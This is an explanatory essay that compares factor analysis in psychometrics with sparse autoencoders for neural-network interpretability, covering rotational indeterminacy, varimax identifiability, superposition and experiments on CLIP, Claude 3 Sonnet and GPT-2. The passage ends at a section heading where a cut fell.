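# Correlated latent factors: what psychometrics teaches about decomposing neural representations

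## Factor models and sparse autoencoders

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among measured variables by a smaller number of unmeasured ones, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study mental ability, and it remains a standard tool of psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a much newer method from interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks. An SAE breaks a network's internal state into a sum of components, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable property of the input. In both fields, an analyst observes many quantities that vary together, fits a model with hidden components, and then has to decide what those components are. The two models share some mathematics, so some psychometric results carry over to networks,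 though several rest on assumptions that SAEs drop.

### Spearman's table

Factor analysis goes back to a table that the English psychologist Charles Spearman published in *General Intelligence* (1904). The table gives the correlations among preparatory-school boys' standing in four school subjects, their ability to tell two musical pitches apart, and their musical talent. A correlation of 1 means two measures agree perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means they have no linear relation.

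| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive, so a boy who did well in Classics tended to do well in everything else, including telling tones apart. The correlations also fall or stay level from left to right and from top to bottom, except that mathematics correlates slightly more with music than with pitch. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and concluded that a single shared influence could produce it. He wrote that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental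 Function (or group of Functions)". He left the psychological nature of that function for later work.

The idea is easy to check by hand. Each measure has a loading, a number for how strongly the shared influence affects it, and the predicted correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.96 for Classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.06. This is a close fit, although Spearman's main correlations for this school come from only 22 boys.

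A single common influence was not enough in every case. When Spearman compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, he estimated a correlation of only 0.86 between what the Latin pair had in common and what the French pair had in common, so each pair shared something that the other lacked. Cases like this need a model with several factors.

### The common factor model

In the notation of Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, the common factor model is

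x = Λξ + ε

Here x is one person's scores on p observed variables, standardised so that each variable has mean 0 and variance 1. The vector ξ contains that person's factor scores, which are their values on m common factors. Λ is a table with p rows and m columns, whose entries, called loadings, are the weights of each factor in each variable. The vector ε contains p unique factors, one per variable, which include measurement error and anything else that the common factors do not explain.

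Nobody observes ξ, so the model has to be tested through the correlations it implies. Assume that the common factors are independent of the unique ones. Multiplying x by its own transpose and averaging over people then removes the cross terms and leaves the implied correlation matrix

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Φ contains the correlations among the factors, Ψ contains the variances of the unique factors (usually with zeros everywhere off the diagonal), and ᵀ denotes the transpose. With a single factor, Φ is just the number 1, and the correlation between two variables is the product of their loadings, which is the rule that fitted Spearman's table. With several factors the analyst has a choice. Orthogonal factors must be uncorrelated, which makes Φ the identity matrix, while oblique factors may correlate.

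Two lines of algebra show that the fit does not determine the factors. Take any invertible matrix M with m rows and columns, scaled so that the new factors also have variance 1. Then

Λξ = (ΛM)(M⁻¹ξ)

(ΛM)(M⁻¹ΦM⁻ᵀ)(ΛM)ᵀ = ΛΦΛᵀ

The new loadings ΛM and the new factors M⁻¹ξ imply exactly the same correlations as the old ones. Because of this property, called rotational indeterminacy, we cannot use a correlation matrix to choose between the two sets, however large the sample.

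In an invented example, two verbal tests load 0.8 on one factor and 0.2 on another, two arithmetic tests load 0.2 and 0.8, and the factors are uncorrelated. The model implies a correlation of 0.68 within each pair of tests and 0.32 between the pairs. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, all four tests load about 0.71 on the first new factor, while on the second the verbal tests load 0.42 and the arithmetic tests −0.42. The implied correlations are still 0.68 and 0.32, so both solutions fit the data equally well. One analyst would report a verbal ability and an arithmetical ability, and another would report a general ability together with a leaning towards words or numbers.

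An analyst has to add restrictions from outside the correlations to determine the axes. Peeters puts the minimum at m² − m, because the matrix M has m² entries and fixing the factor variances accounts for m of them. A ten-factor model therefore needs ninety further restrictions. A one-factor model needs none, though the sign of the factor stays open, so the problem does not arise for Spearman's table. Psychologists have usually looked for simple structure, a pattern in which each variable loads on few factors and each factor on few variables. Even when every loading and factor correlation is known, the factor scores are still not unique, a separate problem called factor indeterminacy.

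### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Many of the vector's coordinates, or neurons, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things rather than to one recognisable thing.

One response is to look for directions in activation space instead of single neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a network's activation as a sum of features, each with a fixed direction and a contribution proportional to its current value. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It requires only that the step from features to activations be linear, so a feature may itself be a complicated function of the text.

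Defining a feature is harder. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They preferred the last but admitted that it was slightly circular. They also noted that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures. As in the example of the four tests, a 45-degree rotation turns one pair into the other. Both pairs have the same span, so preferring "cat" and "car" requires some other justification.

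*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version faces counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes a plane rather than a single direction. This example is disputed, because correlated one-dimensional features compressed into a layer can also produce a circle, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. The weak version has much support but is difficult to refute, and the support depends on which features a researcher thinks to look for. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in which linear classifiers detected whether a stone was black or white with 62–75% accuracy, but whether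 it was "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a neural network can represent more features than it has neurons by representing them as nearly perpendicular directions. A space has room for only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space with many dimensions has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions can overlap slightly, a readout along one also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. This interference is rare enough to tolerate when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

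Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and the paper left open how far the result extends to real networks.

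Shi and colleagues work out an even smaller case that shows what makes the trick possible. They store two features in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently either 0 or 1. A decoder can treat a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It makes a mistake only when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0, just as when neither is present. The scheme therefore depends on the two features seldom occurring together. If each is present 5% of the time, the decoder recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are.

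### The sparse autoencoder

In a trained network nobody knows the feature directions in advance, and researchers use SAEs to estimate them. An SAE is a small network trained on a large collection of activations from one place in the model under study. It has two parts. Writing p for the number of coordinates in an activation h, and m for the number of learned units, or latents, the usual form is

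z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line, the encoder, takes weighted sums of the coordinates, adds an offset b, and replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU). The result z is the code, a list of m latent values for that token. The second line rebuilds the activation from the code. Each column of D is one latent's direction, the columns together form the dictionary, and c is a constant offset. The term "latent" is useful because it doesn't assume that the learned unit matches any feature of the network.

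Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make the following quantity small on average, in a standard objective that also appears in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025):

‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute latent values multiplied by a weight α that the researcher chooses. A larger α gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. Researchers keep the columns of D at length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the columns to compensate. They report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on an input. The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active, and some later designs drop it. TopK SAEs, for instance, keep a fixed number of the largest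 latent values and set the rest to zero.

Without a penalty or constraint of this kind, the rotation problem would return in full. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a linear autoencoder that reconstructs h as WWᵀh, where the dictionary W has perpendicular unit columns. Replacing W with WQ, where Q is any rotation, leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because WQQᵀWᵀh = WWᵀh, but it changes the code from z to Qᵀz. A classifier that uses the whole code loses nothing, because it can undo the rotation, but a researcher who inspects latents one at a time may find a concept that used to occupy one latent spread over many.

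Something similar may happen in practice. Gupte and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, on text that its previous version had generated, and adapted an existing SAE to each new version. Reconstruction largely recovered. Classifiers that used all the latents also recovered, but those restricted to a few latents stayed worse than in a comparison model trained on real text. The algebra shows only that such a divergence is possible, and the experiment does not establish that rotation caused it.

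The sparsity penalty removes most of this freedom. A point with code (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes its code to (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty to 1.41. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) observes that the only changes of latent axes that always preserve such a penalty are reorderings and sign changes, and a non-negative code rules out sign changes too. The penalty therefore favors some axes over others, but these may not be the network's own axes, and repeated training may not find the same ones.

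### How far the two models correspond

Peeters notes that the common factor model can be read as a linear autoencoder. The parts of the two models correspond as follows.

| Common factor model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| one person's scores on p variables, x | one token's activation with p coordinates, h |
| loadings, Λ | dictionary, D |
| factor scores, ξ | code, z |
| unique factors, ε | reconstruction error, h − ĥ |
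| factor correlations, Φ | no parameter; measurable afterwards from the codes |
| restrictions that fix the axes | sparsity penalty or constraint |

The match between unique factors and reconstruction error is the loosest. Factor analysis models the variance that variables share and allows each variable some variance of its own, while the SAE's loss counts all the variance in the activation, shared or not. In this respect an SAE is closer to principal component analysis, which summarises total variance.

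Psychologists compare persons, so two abilities correlate when people who have more of one tend to have more of the other. Researchers fit an SAE to a single network reading many tokens, so two latents correlate when the same stretches of text tend to activate both. These correlations therefore depend on the choice of text as well as the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which two features always occur together in the data and no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if all the French in a collection of text were legal French, one latent for "legal French" could reconstruct the activations as accurately as separate latents for "legal" and "French", with fewer active latents.

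The observed variables differ too. A psychologist selects the tests, and each has a meaning before the analysis begins. In many parts of a network, the individual coordinates of an activation have no such prior meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible transformation to a word embedding and undoing it in the weights that follow would give an identical model with entirely different coordinates. A pattern of high and low loadings on individual coordinates would mean little there. Accordingly, simple structure constrains the loadings, whereas the SAE's penalty applies to the counterpart of the scores.

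The number of components is a deeper difference. Factor models have fewer factors than variables, so m is smaller than p, while SAEs usually have many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Shi and colleagues mention dictionaries of 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were live, and warn against reading such widths as counts of features. SAEs are deliberately this wide because conventional factor analysis returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so it could not list all the features of a layer in superposition. However, the extra latents make the latent values harder to determine. If a factor model had no unique factors, knowing the loadings would be enough to solve for the scores exactly. With more latents than dimensions, infinitely many sets of latent values rebuild the same activation, even when the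 dictionary is known and the reconstruction is perfect, and only the preference for sparse, non-negative codes selects among them.

Classical factor theory often assumes that factors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Everyone has some level of verbal ability, for example, somewhat above or below the average. When Gaussian factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, rotating the axes leaves their whole distribution unchanged, not only their correlations. In an SAE, by contrast, most latents are exactly zero on most tokens, and the rest are positive. Data generated by sparse components cluster along particular directions, which a method that uses more than correlations may be able to find. This gives SAEs a possible way around the rotational indeterminacy of the Gaussian factor model, provided that the network's features really are sparse.

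Discussions of SAEs often treat features as real, separable and hierarchically organised, and psychologists have disputed the same three claims about factors. Features are real if the network uses them in its computation, so that altering one changes the network's behaviour in the way its description predicts. They are separable if the data can determine a distinct direction and value for each, and if one can change while the others stay the same. They are hierarchically organised if the network has broad features with narrower ones beneath them, regardless of the model or dictionary size the analyst chooses.

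## The case that sparsity finds the real components

Realists hold that factors and features exist before anyone analyses the data, and that a good method recovers them. Rotational indeterminacy is a serious objection, because every choice of axes fits the correlations equally well. Realists reply that correlations are only part of the evidence. If each component affects few variables, or is absent from most observations, the data will look simple along the true axes and complicated along others, so an analyst can search for the axes that make the data look simple.

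### Thurstone's simple structure

The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone built his method of factor analysis on this idea in the 1930s and 1940s. He rotated the factors until the table of loadings had as many zeros as possible, which makes sense if a test draws on some abilities and not on others. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, restates his five rules for a table with m factors:

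1. Each variable should have a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Each factor should have at least m zero loadings.
3. For each pair of factors, several variables should have a zero on one but not on the other.
4. With four or more factors, several variables should have zeros on both factors of each pair.
5. Few variables should load on both factors of a pair.

The second rule matters most for realism. An analyst who lets the factors correlate can produce m − 1 zeros in any column of loadings, whatever the data, because each new column is a weighted sum of the m old ones, and m weights are enough to cancel the loadings of m − 1 chosen variables. Over all m columns this gives m² − m zeros, which is the number of restrictions needed to fix the axes. Zeros up to that number are therefore not evidence for realism. Any further zeros have to come from the data, and a large surplus at one position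 of the axes would be a strange coincidence if that position had no special status.

Thurstone checked for this by eye. He plotted the loadings on two factors at a time and looked for what he called radial streaks, lines of points running out from the origin, which a good rotation would align with the axes. If the points filled a circle evenly, he wrote in his 1947 textbook, the figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn" (quoted in Rohe and Zeng, 2020, *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*).

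Realists also expect the same factors to reappear when the tests change. *Factor Analysis* (2004) explains that a component that is just a weighted sum of the observed variables has no existence apart from them, and that a different set of variables gives a different component. Common factors can be independent of any one set of tests, because different tests from the same domain can all depend on them.

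### The box problem

The true factors behind real test scores are unknown, so nobody can check whether a rotation has found them. *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices* cites three early studies that avoided this problem by using physical objects whose structure was known. Thurstone analysed boxes, and Cattell and his co-workers later analysed balls and cups of coffee.

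Thurstone made up twenty boxes and computed twenty quantities from their length x, width y and height z. The quantities listed in the R Project's *ThurstoneBox20* include 2x + 2y, log x, xyz and the diagonal √(x² + y² + z²). The question was whether an analysis of the correlations among these quantities would lead back to the three dimensions. Revelle (2024), in a test file for statistical software, gives the loadings that Jennrich published for this problem in 2002. Nine of the twenty rows are:

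| Quantity | Length factor | Width factor | Height factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| y² | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| z² | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| log x | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| exp y | 0.06 | 0.96 | −0.05 |
| 2x + 2y | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| 2x + 2z | 0.92 | −0.06 | 0.51 |
| 2y + 2z | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| xyz | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Each factor matches one dimension, even though many of the quantities are not linear functions of the dimensions. However, Jennrich specified in advance that 27 loadings should be zero, one for each case in which a quantity does not depend on a dimension, and rotated the factors to bring those loadings as close to zero as possible. A rotation of three factors can force only six zeros, two per factor, but all 27 loadings came out within about 0.06 of zero, so most of these near-zero values must come from the structure of the data.

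For a second version, Thurstone's laboratory measured thirty actual boxes and he computed 26 quantities from their dimensions, according to a passage from his textbook quoted in *ThurstoneBox26* (2024). He recovered the dimensions by rotating the axes by hand. Browne reports that varimax and direct quartimin, two standard computer methods that use no prior knowledge, fail on these data. These methods favour solutions in which each variable loads on one factor, but only three of the 26 quantities depend on a single dimension. Standard programs can therefore miss simple structure that exists in the data.

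### Varimax and the identification theorem

Henry Kaiser published varimax in 1958, and it became the most popular way to rotate factors. Take a table U with n rows and k columns, and let aᵢⱼ be the entry in row i and column j after a rotation R. Varimax is the rotation that maximises

v(R) = Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ² )² ]

The bracketed term is the variance of the squared entries in one column, which is large when a few entries are big and the rest are close to zero. In the earlier example with two verbal and two arithmetic tests, the squared loadings on each factor are 0.64 for one pair and 0.04 for the other, so the variance is 0.09 per factor and the total is 0.18. After the 45-degree rotation, all four tests have equal squared loadings on each factor, and the total falls to 0. No rotation scores above 0.18, so varimax selects the verbal and arithmetical abilities over the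 general ability and the leaning.

On its own, this is only a preference for tidy tables, but Rohe and Zeng prove that under certain conditions the tidy axes are also the true ones. They first use principal component analysis to find the space the factors span. If the true factors are independent, the components, rescaled to equal variance, match the true factor scores in a large sample except for an unknown rotation. Rohe and Zeng then apply varimax to these scores, so the rows of U are observations instead of tests. Because SAEs have sparse codes, the theorem is closer to them than Thurstone's rules are.

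The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution.
- Within an observation, the factors are statistically independent of one another.
- Each factor has variance 1.
- Each factor is leptokurtic, meaning that its kurtosis is above 3.

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviations from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian variable and higher for one with heavier tails. Under these assumptions, a rotation maximises the expected value of v exactly when it undoes the unknown rotation, up to the order and signs of the factors.

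The case of two factors shows why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ, and consider an axis at angle θ, on which an observation has the score a = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ. Expanding the fourth power and averaging gives

E[a⁴] = κ − 2(κ − 3) sin²θ cos²θ

The variance of a is 1 at every angle, so the second term of v is constant and v changes only with this average. If κ is 9, the average is 9 on the true axes and falls to 6 halfway between them. If κ is below 3, the maximum lies at 45 degrees, so varimax picks the axes farthest from the true ones. If κ is exactly 3, as for Gaussian factors, the average is 3 at every angle and varimax cannot distinguish the true axes from any others.

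No other criterion can do better with Gaussian factors, because rotation leaves their distribution unchanged. Rohe and Zeng cite James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that no other distribution of independent variables has this property, so data from any other independent factors contain some information about the original axes. The textbook result that all rotations fit equally well is correct for Gaussian factors, but Rohe and Zeng argue that statisticians wrongly took it to mean that data can never determine the axes.

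A second theorem makes the connection with sparsity. Any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3, and often far above it, provided that its fourth moment is finite. For example, a feature that takes a single nonzero value on 5% of tokens and is zero on the rest has a kurtosis of about 18. When Thurstone looked for zeros and streaks, he was in effect checking that the factors were not Gaussian, although he never described it that way.

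Rohe and Zeng illustrate the method with 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recording which of about 100,000 words each article contained. Plots of the leading components showed radial streaks, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes. The example uses eight factors, far fewer than the number of latents in an SAE. In *Discussion of "Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference"*, Han and Zhang (2022) note that the number of factors often grows with the size of the data. They prove conditions under which varimax works or fails as the number of factors grows or their tails become lighter, but leave open the exact boundary between success and failure.

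### Independent component analysis

Signal processing researchers use the same idea, called independent component analysis (ICA), to separate mixed signals into their sources. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) describes ICA as having the same form as factor analysis but assuming independent, non-Gaussian components. Comon showed in 1994 that under these assumptions only the order and scale of the components remain undetermined. ICA can also use criteria other than varimax, some of which work for light-tailed components. However, Rohe and Zeng note that most ICA results assume little or no noise, whereas their own theorem allows a great deal.

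Identifiability is a weaker claim than realism. Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that talk of recovering the true latent variables presupposes that such variables exist and that the model includes the process that produced the data. The theorems establish only that varimax will find independent, heavy-tailed factors if such factors generated the data. A realist also needs evidence from particular datasets that the factors varimax returns were there to begin with.

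### A test on CLIP embeddings

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), Zhao, Li and colleagues, including Rohe, looked for such evidence in CLIP, a neural network that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. They reasoned that if the representation contains real concepts, it should have preferred directions, and rotating it should make a difference.

They first computed the principal component scores of a set of images and dropped the first component, which mostly reflected the average image. To see what the scores would look like with no preferred directions, they gave each image's row of scores its own random rotation. This preserves the length of every row and destroys any directions that the rows have in common. They then compared the original and rotated scores on two statistics:

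- The kurtosis statistic is the average distance of the components' kurtosis from the Gaussian value of 3.
- The varimax statistic is the highest value of v that any rotation can achieve, so it can pick up directions that do not line up with the original components.

For photographs from the ImageNet validation set, both statistics fell well outside the range of the randomly rotated copies. Zhao and colleagues also ran two controls, and neither came near significance. Random vectors not passed through CLIP gave p-values of 0.55 for kurtosis and 0.60 for varimax, while CLIP's representations of white-noise images gave 0.62 and 0.81. CLIP therefore does not impose the structure found with photographs on every input.

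However, the test only rejects the hypothesis that all directions are alike, so a cloud of points with two clusters would pass it too. To see whether the axes mean anything, Zhao and colleagues rotated the components with varimax and looked at the images that scored highest on each. These were butterflies feeding on flowers for one axis and screws for another, whereas the unrotated components mixed furniture with animals and screws with knitwear. They had chosen the butterfly example by hand and the screw example at random.

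Zhao and colleagues also used the axes to correct a known fault in CLIP. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background is a misleading cue to whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird, and CLIP does badly on birds in unusual surroundings. They split the representations into 50 concepts and set to zero those whose best-matching descriptions shared a background but varied in species. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 38.1% to 60.7%, and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Keeping all 50 concepts gave only 39.0% on the worst group, so the gain came from removing the background concepts, not the compression. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy by less than one point.

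The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the method separated backgrounds from birds, but weaker evidence that the individual axes are real components. Zhao and colleagues' concept directions are perpendicular, so removing several of them removes the whole space they span. Any rotation of those directions within that space would have given the same result.

Heavy tails are also a sign of meaning in the weights of language models. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) converted each neuron's weights into scores for every token in the vocabulary. Neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts had high kurtosis, with a median at the 90th percentile of ordinary neurons in one model and the 95th in another. The researchers then rotated the weights of randomly chosen neurons to increase kurtosis, with a penalty for moving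 too far from the original. For 46–71% of the resulting directions, depending on the model and layer, a written description correctly predicted what would activate the neuron, compared with 33–49% for directions from existing SAEs and 17–25% for a random baseline. However, a standard ICA algorithm that also maximises non-Gaussianity did no better than chance, so high kurtosis alone does not guarantee a useful direction.

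### The parallel case for sparse autoencoders

The argument for SAEs starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a much larger set. If this is right, a model trained to find such sums should recover those features.

Early results fitted this prediction. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and found latents that responded to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model, and found a latent that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. The training objective contains nothing about bridges or DNA, which suggests that latents this easy to name are related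 to the network's own features. This evidence is not conclusive, because a direction can track a nameable property of the text without the network using it.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a simplified SAE recovers the true features. This SAE has no offsets or sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. The true features are independent, each is zero with probability S, and a matrix W compresses them into fewer dimensions. The paper proves that if every pair of feature directions is at least 90 degrees apart and there are at least as many latents as features, then as S approaches 1, using the transpose of W as the encoder minimises the reconstruction loss and recovers the features. If the number of latents equals the number of features, this solution is unique except for the order of the latents.

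One of their examples shows how extreme sparsity helps. Three features share two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, and the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. If only the second feature is active, with value 1, the activation is (0, 1). The encoder computes (0, 1, −1), and ReLU turns this into (0, 1, 0), which matches the original feature values exactly. If the features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The code gives the strongest feature a fifth of its true value and misses the third entirely. When sparsity S is close to 1, inputs with more than one active feature are too rare to matter. SAEs trained on real language models are often far from that limit, with dozens of latents active on each token.

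Other theorems need weaker assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) replaces the extreme limit with a fixed maximum number of features per data point, along with further conditions on the data. The analyst does not have to know the total number of features, and the result identifies the smallest set that meets the conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two trained SAEs without referring to true features. If both reconstruct the activations closely and their codes satisfy several conditions, their dictionaries and codes must be nearly the same. That would rule out an arbitrary choice of axes, though two SAEs could still learn the same directions without the network using them.

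### Does the argument need independence?

The main objection to the realist case is that its clearest theorems, from Rohe and Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues, assume independent components. Mental abilities correlate, and so do the topics, languages and styles of a text. Thurstone himself favoured oblique factors, which can correlate. Varimax on centred data always returns uncorrelated factor scores, so it cannot exactly recover true factors that correlate.

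Realists can answer that independence is sufficient but may not be necessary. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax also works in a model of social networks in which each person belongs to exactly one group. These factors are far from independent, because belonging to one group rules out all the others. The method still works if the analyst does not subtract averages. Each person's row then has one nonzero entry, t, which contributes t⁴ to the sum of fourth powers in v. Rotating the axes spreads the same squared length over several columns, which lowers the sum. The true axes therefore maximize the sum for every person at once, whatever the dependence between the groups.

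This reply applies to components that exclude one another, as the topics of short texts often do, but not to components that tend to occur together. Two non-negative features with a positive correlation are not perpendicular, with or without centring, so varimax cannot return both exactly. Oblique rotation can, and Jennrich's solution to the box problem apparently used it. SAE latents can also correlate. But Rohe and Zeng's guarantee does not extend to either method, and SAEs trained on artificial data with correlated features do not always recover those features.

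## The case that the components are a choice of description

Conventionalists hold that factors and features belong to the description, not to the person or network it describes. They compare them to the grid on a map. Any grid can locate every town, and a navigator picks one for convenience, without supposing that its lines exist on the ground. If two decompositions reproduce the data equally well, conventionalists see no further fact about which is correct. The theorems on sparse and non-Gaussian factors do not settle the question, because they assume that such factors generated the data.

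### Burt, Gould and Carroll

The British psychologist Cyril Burt, who succeeded Spearman at University College London, defended a view of this kind in *The Factors of the Mind* (1940). He regarded factors as principles of classification. A classification of tests can be useful or clumsy whether or not its categories correspond to parts of the brain. Burt was inconsistent, however, and elsewhere described general intelligence as an inborn quantity that some children have more of than others.

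The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked this slide in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He thought Burt's real error was reification, treating an abstraction as a thing, rather than the invention of twin data that other critics had alleged. His target was g, Spearman's name for the general factor. Gould pointed out that a strong general component needs no common cause. He imagined correlating his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies over ten years. All five rise together, so a single, meaningless component would account for almost all of their variation.

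Gould also argued from the fact that the axes can be rotated. In the earlier example of two verbal and two arithmetic tests, a general ability appears on one pair of axes and disappears on the other. He concluded that something that depends on the choice of axes cannot be a thing in the head.

The American psychologist John B. Carroll replied in a 1995 review that Gould had misunderstood the nature and purpose of factor analysis. For *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), Carroll had reanalysed more than 460 datasets, letting the factors correlate and then analysing the correlations among them. Under this procedure g does not simply vanish, as the four tests show. If each test loads on only one factor, every loading must be √0.68, or about 0.82, to give a correlation of 0.68 within each pair. The two factors must then correlate at 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47, to give 0.32 between the pairs. Verbal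 and arithmetical ability therefore still overlap, and a broader factor is one possible explanation. Gould knew about these second-order factors but thought they were usually weak.

The turtle example shows that a general factor in one solution doesn't prove there is a general ability. The argument from rotation is weaker, because the correlation of 0.32 between verbal and arithmetic tests stays the same under every change of axes, and any theory of ability has to account for it. An analyst can represent the correlation as a general factor, as a correlation between two factors, or as small loadings of each test on the other ability. As far as these correlations go, the choice among the three is a matter of convention.

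### Stitching autoencoders together

An analyst who uses an SAE also has to choose its dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size yields what they call canonical units, which are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They trained eight SAEs, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small. They also used two published SAEs for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B.

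Their first method, stitching, works because an SAE's output is a sum of contributions, one per latent. A researcher can therefore add a latent from a large SAE to a small one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. The error should fall if the latent carries information that the small SAE lacked, and rise if the small SAE already had that information, because the combined model then counts it twice.

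Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they called a latent from the larger SAE "novel" if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise.

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same work by Bussmann and Leask, gives the counts for the two smallest SAEs, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. Of the latents in the larger SAE, 657 were novel. When the researchers added these to the smaller SAE one at a time, 628 lowered its error, and all 657 together cut it by almost 10%. One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". On inputs where the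 "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.

The other group was less clear-cut. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 raised the error and 281 lowered it. Bussmann and Leask admit that they chose the threshold somewhat arbitrarily. To use these latents, they replaced the similar ones in the small SAE with the larger SAE's versions. These swaps usually lowered L0, because the larger SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents.

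These results are evidence against uniqueness and completeness, but they do not suggest that all dictionaries are equally good. The small SAE misses something about "make sure", and the loss is measurable.

Two SAEs are harder to compare when one is more accurate and the other is sparser. Bussmann and Leask also collected novel latents from successively larger SAEs into one "Frankenstein" model and retrained its decoder. With 40,214 latents, it reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But Frankenstein models keep many more latents active. A version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, compared with 44.1 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Nobody has established how much of a gain in accuracy justifies an extra active latent, so the data alone don't show which kind of model is better.

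### Taking a latent apart

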